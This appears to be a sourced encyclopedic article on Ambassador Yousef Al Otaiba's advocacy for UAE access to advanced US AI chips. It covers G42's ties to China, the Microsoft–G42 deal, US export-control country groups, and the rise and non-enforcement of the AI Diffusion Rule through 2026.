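# Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on UAE access to US AI chips

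## Yousef Al Otaiba and US control of chip exports to the UAE

Yousef Al Otaiba is the ambassador of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) to the United States. Since 2024 he has been his government's main public voice in Washington on its effort to buy very large numbers of advanced American chips for artificial intelligence (AI). For most of that time, sellers needed a US licence to ship these chips to the UAE. The US government was slow to grant licences because officials and members of Congress feared that China would get the chips or the use of them.

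Al Otaiba took up his post on 28 July 2008 and has held the rank of Minister of State since 2017, according to his official UAE Embassy biography, *Yousef Al Otaiba*. He had previously spent eight years as director of international affairs for Mohamed bin Zayed, now the UAE's president. The biography also credits him with a "critical role" in the 2009 civilian nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States. In the chip debate, Emirati officials cite that agreement as proof that their country can look after sensitive technology, according to *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

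An ambassador speaks for his government, so Al Otaiba's statements are good evidence of Emirati policy, and the UAE suffers politically if they prove false. But under US export law, a promise about how a buyer will use chips is binding only once the Commerce Department writes it into a licence or a rule. US officials also treat Emirati assurances as claims to check. In December 2024, for example, the White House told Congress that the UAE had denied arming a paramilitary force in Sudan, and promised to assess the denial within weeks (Zengerle, 2024, *Biden to report to US Congress on UAE assurance*). Still, The National (2026) called the UAE's assurances on chips a vital part of Washington's eventual decision to allow the purchases.

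### Where he speaks

Al Otaiba communicates most plainly through signed statements on the embassy's website. *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba* (May 2025) presented the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership, a new agreement between the two governments, and *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization* (November 2025) welcomed a set of chip approvals. The embassy also posted the May statement on X, and UAE Preferred, a site that promotes Emirati trade and investment, republished the November one as *Ambassador Al Otaiba’s Statement on US–UAE Chip Export Deal*. Al Otaiba also writes opinion pieces for newspapers such as the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Financial Times*, writes letters to business, and speaks at conferences, including the AI+ Expo in Washington in May 2026.

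The embassy also pays firms to make its case. The Foreign Agents Registration Act requires people who lobby or do publicity in the United States for a foreign government to register, report their work every six months and label the material they send out. Accredited diplomats are exempt while they keep to diplomatic functions, according to the Department of Justice's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Al Otaiba therefore files nothing, and the public record of the embassy's lobbying comes from the filings of the firms it hires.

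Much of the work in that record is arranging access. Akin Gump's *Supplemental Statement* (2025), the law firm's filing for the first half of that year, reports advice to the embassy on export-control policy. It also lists dozens of emails, mostly to congressional offices, requesting meetings about "AI and MGX", MGX being a state-backed Abu Dhabi fund for AI investment. American Defense International, which works for the embassy through Akin Gump, received $275,000 in the six months to January 2026. Its *Supplemental Statement* (2026) shows that it asked several congressional offices that month to meet the ambassador, though the subjects listed were mainly arms, Sudan and the annual defence bill. Some firms simply pass on his messages. During the Iranian attacks of March 2026, Gilliland & McKinney (2026) sent an email headed "FYI, ICYMI - from Ambassador Al Otaiba", with the required label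 at the foot.

UAE Preferred has a similar origin. Soliman (2025) disclosed in *Supplemental Statement* that a registered consultant designed and oversaw it for the embassy's trade office. The front page of the sample filed with the Justice Department (UAE Preferred, 2025) tied a new US AI plan to the UAE's promise to invest $1.4 trillion in America.

The embassy also helps analysts visit the UAE. It suggested some of the meetings on the CSIS researchers' trip in late 2024, and in December 2025 it sponsored a tour for think-tank staff. One guest, a supporter of chip controls on China, admitted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Notes from the UAE* (2025) to having no illusions about why the embassy had invited them. The CSIS group still advised Washington to "proceed with caution", so the embassy's help does not seem to have secured its agreement. But Al Otaiba has reportedly blocked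 a meeting as well. The Media Line's *UAE Ambassador Obstructs Meetings Between Emirati AI Firm and US Congressional Staffers* cites a congressional spokesperson who said that in July 2024 he "personally intervened" to stop House committee staff from meeting the company at the centre of the dispute.

### Why the UAE needs American chips

The UAE is trying to build an economy that can outlast oil. In March 2024 the embassy published a white paper on AI, and Al Otaiba's opening letter described a country moving "from commodities to 'compute'" (quoted in The Circuit's *U.S. is ‘most important partner’ in AI, UAE envoy Al Otaiba says*). Government strategists told CSIS researchers that they want AI to supply 20 percent of non-oil GDP by 2031, and the national AI strategy projects a contribution of about $91 billion. The country has no advanced chip industry of its own, but it has money and abundant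 energy and builds quickly, which appeals to American companies that struggle to find power for data centres at home.

A single 100-megawatt data centre holds 50,000 to 60,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that dominated AI work in 2023 and 2024, according to figures that Microsoft and G42 executives gave CSIS. G42 planned tens of gigawatts of data-centre capacity around the world. Each gigawatt takes hundreds of thousands of chips, and Adamson (2025) wrote in *The UAE's Trump-Era AI Strategy* that only the United States could provide them at the time. Huawei was eager to sell the UAE an alternative, but US controls had limited the quality and number of chips that China could make.

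Buying through a third country does not avoid US export controls. The controls cover re-exports as well as direct sales, and they apply to certain products that foreign factories make with American technology or software. An Nvidia chip made in Taiwan therefore still needs US permission to enter a restricted country.

G42, formally Group 42 Holding, is the main Emirati buyer. The Abu Dhabi company has businesses in data centres, cloud computing and AI applications. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the UAE's national security adviser and oversees several sovereign wealth funds. The state investor Mubadala holds a minority stake, the American private equity firm Silver Lake bought another in 2021 for about $800 million, and Microsoft agreed in April 2024 to invest $1.5 billion. G42 owns the cloud company Core42 and, according to CSIS, 60 percent of the data centre developer Khazna.

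G42 is hard to treat as an ordinary commercial customer because the UAE's national security adviser chairs it. A US official weighing a sale to G42 is largely deciding how far to trust the Emirati state, which is why an ambassador's assurances are relevant. The company's past ties to Chinese firms made the decision harder.

### How the controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes most US export controls on commercial technology and grants export licences. Whether a seller needs a licence depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it.

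The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sets export controls by destination using country groups, which sort countries by the kind of concern they raise or the degree of trust they enjoy. In October 2022 it imposed controls on advanced AI chips bound for China. A year later, its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), in force from 17 November 2023, extended the licence requirement to countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 unless they also belonged to the favoured groups A:5 or A:6. The UAE was in D:4 and in neither favoured group. *Commerce Department Strengthens Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Controls*, by the law firm Kelley Drye, used the UAE as the example of a newly affected country.

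| Country group | Main reason for listing | Advanced AI chips under the 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|
| D:1 | National security | Licence needed; BIS presumes approval unless the country is also in D:5 |
| D:4 (the UAE until July 2026) | Missile technology | Licence needed; BIS presumes approval unless the country is also in D:5 |
| D:5 (includes China) | US arms embargo | Licence needed; BIS presumes denial |
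| A:5 and A:6 | Closer partners of the United States | No licence needed on grounds of destination |

If the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country, BIS presumes denial even when the chips are going somewhere else. For example, this presumption applies to a Chinese company's branch in Dubai.

D:4 is an odd tool for the purpose because BIS designed it with missiles in mind. The same listing subjected the UAE to controls on missile-related uses, as Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* notes. In 2023 BIS also used the group to cover places with a higher risk of diversion, which means passing a controlled item, or access to it, to someone who isn't allowed to have it. Emirati officials disliked being listed with countries such as Yemen and Pakistan, and one complained to the CSIS researchers of being "grouped with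 our crazy neighbors". The complaint has some merit, since a missile list does not measure how well a country guards its data centres. But it does not answer the worry about China, which rested on the UAE's own commercial and military ties to that country. The UAE moved to A:5 in July 2026, with special limits on AI chips that the law firm Covington describes.

In addition to its country groups, BIS keeps the Entity List, which names individual foreign organisations. Exports to a listed organisation need additional licences and are ineligible for most licence exceptions (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023). Each entry has its own licence review policy, which is usually to refuse. For a company like G42, a listing would be far worse than the chip rule because it could cut off a wide range of American technology at once.

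### Two ways to lose a chip

US officials worry that China could benefit from chips in the UAE in two ways. Someone could resell or move the servers to a Chinese buyer, or a Chinese customer could rent computing time remotely while the chips stay in the UAE.

Remote use is harder to police. An inspector can count servers and check serial numbers, but cannot tell from them who is logged in or what model they are training. The 2023 rule dealt mainly with shipments. On cloud services, BIS only asked the public what additional rules might be needed and how a provider could tell that a customer was developing a powerful model. The conditions attached to individual licences were therefore the main protection against remote use.

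The National (2025) reported that in May 2025 Al Otaiba promised audits, outside validation and oversight by both governments, and said these measures would protect the chips from diversion and unauthorised access.

### One server, early 2024

Suppose that in February 2024 an American company wants to sell G42 a single server containing eight H100s.

The seller first classifies the product. The H100 is powerful enough to fall under entry 3A090 of the US control list, and entry 4A090 covers computers that contain such chips. The server is going to a D:4 country, so the sale needs a licence. It would need one even if the customer were an American cloud company equipping its own data centre in Abu Dhabi, because the requirement depends on the destination.

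Next the seller checks the buyer. G42 is not on the Entity List and has its headquarters in Abu Dhabi, so BIS's declared policy is to presume approval. That would change if G42 planned to hand the server to the local subsidiary of a Chinese firm. The seller must also ask about the end use and follow up on anything suspicious.

The seller, rather than G42 or the embassy, then applies to BIS, but G42 has to supply much of the information about the site and its users. BIS estimates that the form takes 29.4 minutes to complete.

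The review takes much longer. BIS normally shares such applications with the Departments of Defense, State and Energy, and if they disagree, the case goes to committees of more senior officials. A 1995 executive order sets a limit of 90 days, but this period can be paused, for instance while the US government seeks assurances from the buyer's government about the end use. At that point a promise from the Emirati government can become a formal part of the review, and a vague or late one can delay the sale.

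If the agencies agree, BIS can attach conditions. G42 showed the CSIS researchers a list of its licence requirements, which included restrictions on dealings with Entity List organisations, inspections, security monitoring of the computers, record-keeping and a duty to notify BIS of any breach. G42 said it had added more than 100 security controls from a US government standard, along with closer checks on customers who train the most advanced models. The customer checks are the most relevant to remote use. CSIS judged that many of the measures were normal for a commercial data centre and that their value against a hostile state depended on technical details it could not assess. The conditions also cost money, and a G42 executive complained of losing customers to less regulated competitors. A seller or buyer who finds the terms too burdensome can withdraw at this point.

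The sale can also stall without being refused, because even under a presumption of approval, reviewers may still have doubts about G42 or face questions in Congress. In late 2024, about a year after the rule took effect, the US government reportedly approved licences to send Nvidia chips to a Microsoft-operated data centre in the UAE. Delay also hurt US interests. A senior Microsoft representative told CSIS that Huawei was exploiting the slow approvals "to the extreme" in its effort to win Emirati officials back.

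## G42's Chinese ties and the Microsoft deal, 2024

The dispute over G42 became public in late November 2023, when The New York Times reported that Biden administration officials were pressing the company to break with Chinese suppliers such as Huawei, the telecoms equipment maker under US sanctions. The newspaper also reported that the CIA had issued a classified report on G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, according to Fortune (2023). White House officials had reportedly raised their concerns with Sheikh Tahnoon in June 2023, according to The Washington Institute, a think tank. In December Xiao told the Financial Times that G42 had to choose between the United States and China: "We cannot work with both sides."

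### Gallagher's letter

On 3 January 2024 Mike Gallagher, the Wisconsin Republican who chaired the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. He asked her department to examine whether G42 and 13 subsidiaries and affiliates belonged on the Entity List, the US export blacklist, and to explain by 2 February why it had left off any of them. The committee released the letter six days after he wrote it (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, 2024).

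Gallagher alleged that G42 worked extensively with China's military, intelligence services and state-owned companies. Much of the detail concerned Xiao, who had held leadership posts at Pegasus, a subsidiary of the Emirati surveillance company DarkMatter. Gallagher called DarkMatter a spyware developer and a corporate affiliate of G42. Pegasus had opened a subsidiary in Beijing with Xiao as its executive director. Six of the 13 companies on Gallagher's list had Pegasus or DarkMatter in their names.

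The letter also said that G42 had active relationships with Huawei and with BGI, a Chinese genomics company. BIS had put BGI subsidiaries on the Entity List in March 2023. Gallagher feared that G42 would give BGI the analytical capacity to exploit Americans' genetic data, and that Huawei could get advanced hardware and cloud computing through G42. He also worried about research, because Xiao held a leadership position at Abu Dhabi's AI university, which had extensive ties to Chinese universities under US export controls.

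Gallagher detailed G42's Chinese ties using press reports and documents that the committee had reviewed, but he did not describe a case in which G42 passed an American chip or program to a Chinese organisation. He wrote of a "significant risk" of diversion and asked BIS to find out whether any had happened.

G42 responded on 11 January with its *Statement on the New York Times article*, which "categorically" denied the alleged connections to the Chinese government and its military industry and called partnerships with Chinese companies standard practice in the industry. It did not discuss DarkMatter, BGI or any other company Gallagher had named. G42 also said that its strategy since 2022 had been to align with American partners and not engage with Chinese companies. That date is hard to reconcile with a senior G42 representative's statement to the CSIS researchers that the company did not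 sell its stakes in three Chinese technology firms, including TikTok's owner ByteDance, until November 2023.

### What G42 gave up

In February 2024 G42's $10 billion investment arm, 42X Fund, told the Financial Times that it had sold all its investments in China. Xiao told Bloomberg News that G42 therefore no longer needed any physical presence there (BNN Bloomberg (2024)). The Washington Institute valued the ByteDance stake alone at about $100 million. Gallagher welcomed the news on 10 February, but said only that G42 had reduced its exposure (Export Compliance Daily, *UAE Firm Sells Chinese Investment Amid US Pressure* (2024)).

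Five months later Bloomberg reported that the buyer of G42's Chinese holdings was Lunate, an Abu Dhabi investment vehicle. Sheikh Tahnoon, G42's chairman, also oversees Lunate, so the shares remained under his supervision after the sale. CSIS wrote that this raised serious questions about whether G42 and the wider UAE meant to divest at all.

The shares were probably never the main danger. G42 described them as passive investments, and a minority stake in ByteDance would not by itself let ByteDance use G42's servers. Chinese equipment in G42's data centres was a more direct worry because it would sit alongside the American chips. G42 representatives told CSIS that the company had scrapped Chinese hardware worth $1.7 billion to $2 billion, including Huawei's, although one admitted that a sizeable part had already lost much of its value. Microsoft officials said their own staff had watched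 workers remove and discard Huawei equipment. Microsoft's account is the best evidence that G42 really removed the hardware, since it does not rest on G42's word alone, but Microsoft also wanted the partnership to go ahead.

CSIS researchers still had doubts. They wondered whether the two governments had a quiet understanding, because China had not publicly complained about the removals, although it had retaliated against other countries for similar steps. They also pointed to e&, the state-owned telecoms company that holds the other 40 percent of Khazna, the main developer of Microsoft's AI data centres in the UAE. In February 2024, while G42 was advertising its break with China, e& signed a new memorandum with Huawei on energy-efficient networks, which also covered data centres.

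### The Microsoft investment

On 15 April 2024 Microsoft announced that it would pay $1.5 billion for a minority stake in G42. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, would join G42's board, and the two companies would support a $1 billion fund for developers. G42 agreed to move its data platform and other essential systems to Microsoft's cloud, Azure (Microsoft (2024)).

Microsoft and G42 also signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. The two governments were consulted closely on the text, but neither signed it as a treaty partner, and Microsoft (2025) later described it as a binding framework "between two private companies". The agreement covers cybersecurity, physical security, export controls, data protection, responsible AI and checks on customers.

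Reuters' *Microsoft, G42 deal could transfer key US chips and AI tech abroad* reported in May that the deal required G42 to find out who was using Microsoft's technology and stop Chinese firms from training AI models with it. If G42 broke the terms, Microsoft could impose financial penalties and enforce them through arbitration in London, which would avoid the Emirati courts and allow it to seize assets in many countries. A company that wants to expand abroad has reason to take that threat seriously. But enforcement depended on Microsoft accusing a partner in which it had just invested $1.5 billion. The companies also had not published the safeguards, so outsiders could not judge them.

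The deal had two phases. In the first, Microsoft would restrict transfers of sensitive technology to G42. The second could involve exporting advanced chips and model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone with a copy can use to run it. This phase needed Commerce Department approval, and Smith gave no firm timetable. He said the companies still had to work out how to protect the weights, which nobody could yet encrypt while a model was running. One option was a "vault within a vault", a physically separate area of a data centre with restricted access.

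In June 2024 Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, called the deal a "positive development" because it replaced Huawei with Microsoft (Lim (2024), in *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft’s investment*). Congress was divided. Senator Marco Rubio, the senior Republican on the Intelligence Committee, had "serious concerns" about how well the Commerce Department was protecting American technology, while Representative Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, said Congress should welcome countries that align themselves with the United States (The Circuit's *Second Thoughts* (2024)). Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the executive branch had not given Congress a comprehensive briefing. Microsoft later said it had consulted members and staff of both parties while drafting the assurance agreement and had changed the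 text in response.

### What Al Otaiba wrote

Al Otaiba signed two texts on AI that spring. One was the opening letter of the UAE Embassy's March white paper, *Forging the Future of AI Together* (2024), which the embassy updated in April after the Microsoft announcement. The letter calls advanced technology the "newest pillar" of the relationship with the United States and lists G42 first among the Emirati organisations working with American partners. It does not mention China or export controls.

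The white paper's only claim about export controls is that G42's American partnerships all "follow US export licensing requirements" through a "G42-created Regulated Technology Environment", a set of physical, cyber and audit controls for handling US-controlled technology. The paper does not describe the controls or name anyone outside G42 who had checked them, so at this stage the claim was only an assertion. It also says that regulators in both countries had "consistently cleared" commercial partnerships in fields including AI and semiconductors. That was a generous description, because in the spring of 2024 G42 was waiting for chip licences and a House committee chairman had asked the Commerce Department to consider blacklisting it.

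Under "Notable Statements", the white paper's last page quotes the same chairman, Gallagher, calling the UAE "a critical and powerful ally" that would matter even more as AI advanced. The paper gives the source only as "Press Release", but in the March edition the embassy's link leads to his statement on G42's sale of its Chinese holdings. The passage marked in the link continues past the quoted sentence and ends with "research relationships with PRC entities". The praise was genuine, but it came from a statement about G42's exposure to China, and the white paper does not mention that Gallagher was also one of G42's leading critics.

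The second text was an opinion article for Bloomberg on 30 April, two weeks after the Microsoft announcement. Al Otaiba (2024), in *AI’s Future Is Being Forged by the US and the UAE*, wrote that the two countries were preparing a "new playbook" for AI and based it on four principles:

1. Governments should work together more closely. The UAE would offer computing power, open-source models and money to poorer countries, and was finalising an agreement with Washington on the ethical and fair use of AI, with standards for data protection and security.
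2. AI's demand for energy should not come at the expense of climate goals. He pointed to Emirati solar and nuclear power.
3. AI should benefit society in areas such as health care and education, and middle powers and the Global South should have access to it.
4. Governments and private investors should raise the capital together. The UAE would commit "hundreds of billions of dollars".

He offered the Microsoft deal as an example of how the playbook could work for private companies. Yet the article does not say that the deal was controversial, and it never mentions China, Huawei or export controls, although Washington's consent to the second phase depended on them. He asks who controls data and computing power, but his answer is about fair access for poorer countries.

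Al Otaiba was making the positive case to a general audience. By omitting the matter, he also avoided personally claiming that G42 had broken with China, which later reporting might have contradicted. He was hardly trying to keep it secret, since Xiao had discussed the choice between the two powers in the Financial Times and the UAE's AI minister, Omar Al Olama, spoke of "complete alignment" with the United States on AI that June.

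One of Al Otaiba's predictions can be checked against the September 2024 meeting in Washington between President Biden and the UAE's president, Mohamed bin Zayed. According to CSIS, the visit produced a bilateral AI cooperation agreement. When the article appeared, the two governments had no agreement covering the transfer of sensitive technology under the Microsoft deal, as Reuters reported in May.

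### The cancelled meetings of July 2024

John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, had succeeded Gallagher as chairman of the House China committee. On 11 July he and McCaul wrote to Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser. In their letter, published in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul, Moolenaar Underscore Potential Risks, Request Intelligence Briefing* (2024), they asked for an official intelligence assessment of G42's links to the Chinese Communist Party and military before the partnership went further. They said the second phase would need much stronger safeguards than the first.

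The chairmen wrote that G42 and its affiliates still had active ties to Chinese-linked organisations, including some working to evade US sanctions and export controls, but they did not name any. In background notes issued with the letter, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2024) said that G42 had cut ties with "some" problematic Chinese organisations. Both documents also raised a recent trip to China by the UAE's president, who had reportedly discussed cooperation on AI there.

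Staff from both parties on the House China committee were due in the Gulf from 16 to 19 July to discuss chip exports, but their planned meetings with G42 and Emirati officials did not take place. A committee spokesperson told Reuters that Al Otaiba had "personally intervened" to stop the meetings and had cited the letter to Sullivan. The spokesperson added that Congress would now look harder at the Microsoft deal, and that Saudi officials, by contrast, had been "very eager" to meet the staff (Alper).

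An embassy spokesperson, however, said there had "clearly" been "a miscommunication around the visit" and that the embassy had heard of the delegation only shortly before it was due to arrive. The spokesperson added that the embassy briefed the committee regularly and had met many of its members and staff in recent months. G42 referred questions to the Emirati government, and the State Department declined to comment.

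In both accounts, the meetings fell through. It is not established whether Al Otaiba ordered the cancellation, or why. The claim that he did comes from one unnamed person who had been briefed on the events and worked for a committee in open conflict with G42. No published letter or message from the ambassador supports it. But in its reply, as Reuters reported it, the embassy did not deny that he had stepped in and did not address the claim about the letter. Both versions could be true if the embassy learned of the trip late and the ambassador then used his objection to the letter as a reason to call it off.

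Whatever the cause, the cancellation hurt the Emirati case. G42 was asking Washington to trust safeguards it had not published, and the staff of its most persistent critics had lost a chance to question the company about them in person. The CSIS researchers did tour a G42 data centre a few months later, on a trip made with the embassy's help.

### Later evidence on the break with China

In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that US intelligence agencies had learned in 2022, before the divestment, that G42 had provided technology to Huawei, and that China had used it to extend the range of its PL-15 and PL-17 air-to-air missiles. Two sources said the technology included software to optimise the missiles' flight, according to Middle East Eye's *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles*. The Financial Times said it was unclear whether G42 knew the Chinese military would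 use the technology, and that the UAE may not have broken any law.

*New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China* (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute that favours a hard line on China, acknowledged that the report was unconfirmed. It still urged the Trump administration to consider suspending technology transfers to the UAE and revoking existing export licences. Neither Middle East Eye nor FDD includes a response from G42 or the Emirati government. The closest thing to a reply is G42's January 2024 denial, made almost two years before the report.

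If the intelligence was right, that denial was wrong on an important point, because G42's technology had reached China's arms industry, whether or not the company intended it. The agencies had the information by 2022, so the report does not show that G42 broke the promises it made in late 2023 and 2024. The date also means that parts of the US government knew of the allegation before the White House backed the Microsoft deal.

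In a July 2026 account more favourable to G42, the Wall Street Journal reported that the CIA had sent a veteran officer, Jonny Gannon, to Abu Dhabi in 2023 to assess whether the company could be trusted with American technology. He worked under diplomatic cover and looked into G42's leadership, Chinese partnerships and security. Over time, Emirati officials also learned through him what Washington wanted G42 to change, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Secret CIA mission reportedly boosted US-UAE AI cooperation*. In June 2024 Gannon flew to Washington on a private plane with Sheikh Tahnoon (Outlook India's *Who Is Sheikh Tahnoon Bin Zayed?*).

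The Journal concluded that the operation had helped ease American suspicions. Its account suggests that G42 made changes in response to specific US demands and that an American officer was close enough to observe them, so the break is less likely to have been purely cosmetic. But Gannon later advised the company he had come to investigate, so his confidence in it is weaker evidence than an independent audit would be. None of these accounts identifies an American chip, or computing time on one, that reached China through G42 after the divestment.

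### The chips cleared in December

On 7 December 2024, Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported that the US government had approved the export of advanced AI chips to a facility in the UAE that Microsoft operated under its partnership with G42. One source said the approval dated from September. Microsoft and the Commerce Department declined to comment, and G42 did not respond.

The licence put the main duties on Microsoft, which had to keep out personnel from countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, and anyone on the Entity List. The ban covered people physically in China, the Chinese government and employees of any organisation with its headquarters there. A third source said it also covered people under Treasury sanctions. To address remote use, the licence also barred anyone from using the facility or its chips to train models for people from the embargoed countries.

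These terms let Washington approve the sale without settling the argument over G42. An American company ran the site and answered to BIS for it, and could lose its licences if Chinese users gained access. The quantities were also small compared with what the UAE wanted. Microsoft said in 2025 that its Biden-era licences had allowed it to build up the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the UAE, using a mix of Nvidia's A100, H100 and H200 chips. The A100 is the oldest and weakest of the three, so the actual number of chips was lower, and less than half of what a single 100-megawatt data centre can hold.

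## The AI Diffusion Rule and the May 2025 agreement

On 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule, a general system to replace one-off deals like the one behind Microsoft's data centre in the UAE. The rule required a licence to send the most advanced AI chips to any country, but exempted some buyers and capped how many chips the rest could get. It took effect at once, although companies had until 15 May to comply.

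The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Companies based in the United States or one of 18 partners, such as Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could buy chips for use within that group without a licence. BIS applied a presumption of denial to licence applications for Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. All other countries, including the UAE, were in the second tier. Unlike the missile list, this tier included Switzerland, Greece and Poland, as Combs noted in *Microsoft urges Trump to loosen AI chip restrictions*. It also included Yemen and Pakistan.

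Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), a law firm's summary, puts the cap for each second-tier country at 790 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of computing power. That equals about 50,000 high-end chips at 15,800 units each, and a more powerful chip would use up more of the cap. The cap covered the whole period from 2025 to 2027, according to DLA Piper's *Commerce Department unveils new rules on responsible diffusion of artificial intelligence technology* (2025). A government could double it by aligning its export controls, clean energy and technology security with the United States.

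An Emirati project could get chips in four ways:

| Route | Limit | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Small order | About 1,700 advanced chips per buyer per year | No licence, but the seller must ship directly to the buyer |
| Ordinary licence | About 50,000 chips for the whole country, or 100,000 with a government agreement | BIS presumes approval until the country reaches its cap, then refuses |
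| National validated end user | About 320,000 chips per company over two years | The company must pass a US government review and meet security standards |
| Universal validated end user | 7 percent of a company's AI computing power in any one second-tier country | Open only to companies from the first tier, such as Microsoft |

Only chips sold under an ordinary licence counted against the country's cap.

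### The sale to G42 under the new rule

The single server with eight H100s, which needed a licence in early 2024, would not have needed one under the Diffusion Rule. Eight chips are far below the small-order limit, and neither G42 nor its parent has its headquarters in an embargoed country. The seller would have obtained a certificate from G42 that G42 was within its yearly limit, sent BIS a copy and shipped the server.

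A large order would have been much harder. If G42 had filled one 100-megawatt data centre with 50,000 to 60,000 H100s, that building alone would have used up the UAE's cap until the end of 2027. BIS would then have refused every further licence application, including those from unrelated Emirati buyers.

G42 would therefore have needed to become a national validated end user. In a Carnegie Endowment commentary, *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread*, Winter-Levy (2025) named G42 as an example of a company that could apply. Applicants had to report any dealings with governments and militaries in embargoed countries, which would have reopened the questions Gallagher had raised about China. G42 would also have had to promise not to use the chips for abuses such as mass surveillance. According to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence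 Diffusion*, the security requirements included FedRAMP High, a demanding US government standard for cloud services, and checks on ownership, suppliers and staff. If BIS had approved, G42 could have bought enough H100s for five or six such data centres.

The alternative was to let an American company own the chips. Microsoft could have put up to 7 percent of its AI computing power in the UAE if it kept at least half of the total in the United States and no more than a quarter in second-tier countries.

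### Why Biden wanted the rule and companies did not

The administration wanted the world's AI to run "on American rails" without moving the most important computing power abroad, according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). These aims conflict because generous chip sales draw countries away from Chinese suppliers but also let the most capable systems run outside the United States and its closest allies.

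Winter-Levy traced the rule's design partly to the G42 case. Officials liked the result of the G42 talks, but the talks had lasted months and would be hard to repeat for every country. The rule instead offered standard terms, with American cloud companies and vetted local firms controlling who could use the chips. Alan Estevez, the Commerce undersecretary in charge of export controls, defended the rule on military grounds, saying AI could improve targeting, logistics and autonomous warfare (Combs, in *US commerce official defends Biden’s AI diffusion rules after Nvidia criticisms*).

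Nvidia called the rule a "200-plus-page regulatory morass". A source at the company told Combs that the rule would make it harder for countries such as the UAE to build capacity for ordinary uses, including health care and scientific research. The small-order exemption addresses much of this complaint, since few hospitals or universities need more than 1,700 advanced chips a year. But it would not have helped an Emirati cloud company that wanted tens of thousands of chips to serve such customers.

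Microsoft had a better argument. Brad Smith, its president, wrote in February 2025 that customers in second-tier countries had lost confidence that they could buy enough computing power in future, and that China would benefit as it had in 5G telecoms. A customer planning a ten-year data centre cares about supply after 2027, and BIS had set no caps beyond that year. But the argument depends on China having chips to sell. Winter-Levy wrote that Biden officials saw no evidence that China could export them in large numbers, and that Huawei did not appear to have equipped any data centre abroad with its own advanced chips. He added that the American advantage could erode as Chinese production grew.

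Al Otaiba does not appear to have commented publicly on the rule or on the UAE's place in the second tier. The National (2025) reported that Emirati officials discussed chip exports at the White House in March, and a source "familiar with the UAE's AI ambitions" told Combs that the American industry's criticism "speaks for itself". Neither report names the ambassador. The embassy's lobbyists were advising it on export controls at the time, so he may have pressed the matter in private.

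On 21 March, three days after Sheikh Tahnoon dined with President Trump, the White House announced a UAE pledge to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States. Adamson wrote in April that the UAE could use the pledge to seek an end to the AI Diffusion Rule or a better tier under it before the May deadline.

### A rule that nobody enforced

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department said it would not enforce the rule. On 15 May Trump met the UAE's president in Abu Dhabi.

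The department did this by press release. The web page said Commerce had "announced" a rescission, while the PDF said it had "initiated" one. The PDF was more accurate, because the rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations. A year later the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, found the rule was still legally in effect. The GAO also concluded that the decision not to enforce the rule was itself a rule that Commerce had to submit to Congress (GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026)).

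Sellers were unsure which rules applied. An official of the Semiconductor Industry Association said some companies had been told they could still use the rule's new licence exemptions, according to Export Compliance Daily's *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is Incredibly Unclear Industry Officials Say* (2025). A company selling G42 the eight-chip server in June 2025 would have had good reason to ask BIS before relying on the small-order exemption.

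According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, the decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule changed none of the licence requirements that predated 2025. The UAE was still in group D:4, so G42 still needed licences for its large orders. With the cap gone, the number of chips it could get once again depended on negotiation between the two governments.

The rule's formal end took another 18 months. A draft replacement disappeared from the government's regulatory tracking system in March 2026 (Tom's Hardware's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*). BIS removed most of the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It kept an exemption for chip manufacturing and its worldwide controls on chips made abroad with American technology. It also restored the earlier licence requirements for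 groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, but the UAE had left D:4 by then.

### What the two governments announced in May

During Trump's visit the two governments announced the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership and plans for a 5-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. G42, OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank partnered on Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt project within the campus, and planned to have the first 200 megawatts ready in 2026. The UAE also promised to invest in US digital infrastructure.

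A preliminary agreement provided for about 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, according to the New Lines Institute's *U.S.-UAE AI Cooperation*. The Diffusion Rule would have allowed the whole country about a tenth of that number over three years under ordinary licences. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, estimated that the full campus could support 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips, more than any other major AI project announced by then (Combs, in *UAE ambassador promotes technology security of AI acceleration plans with US*).

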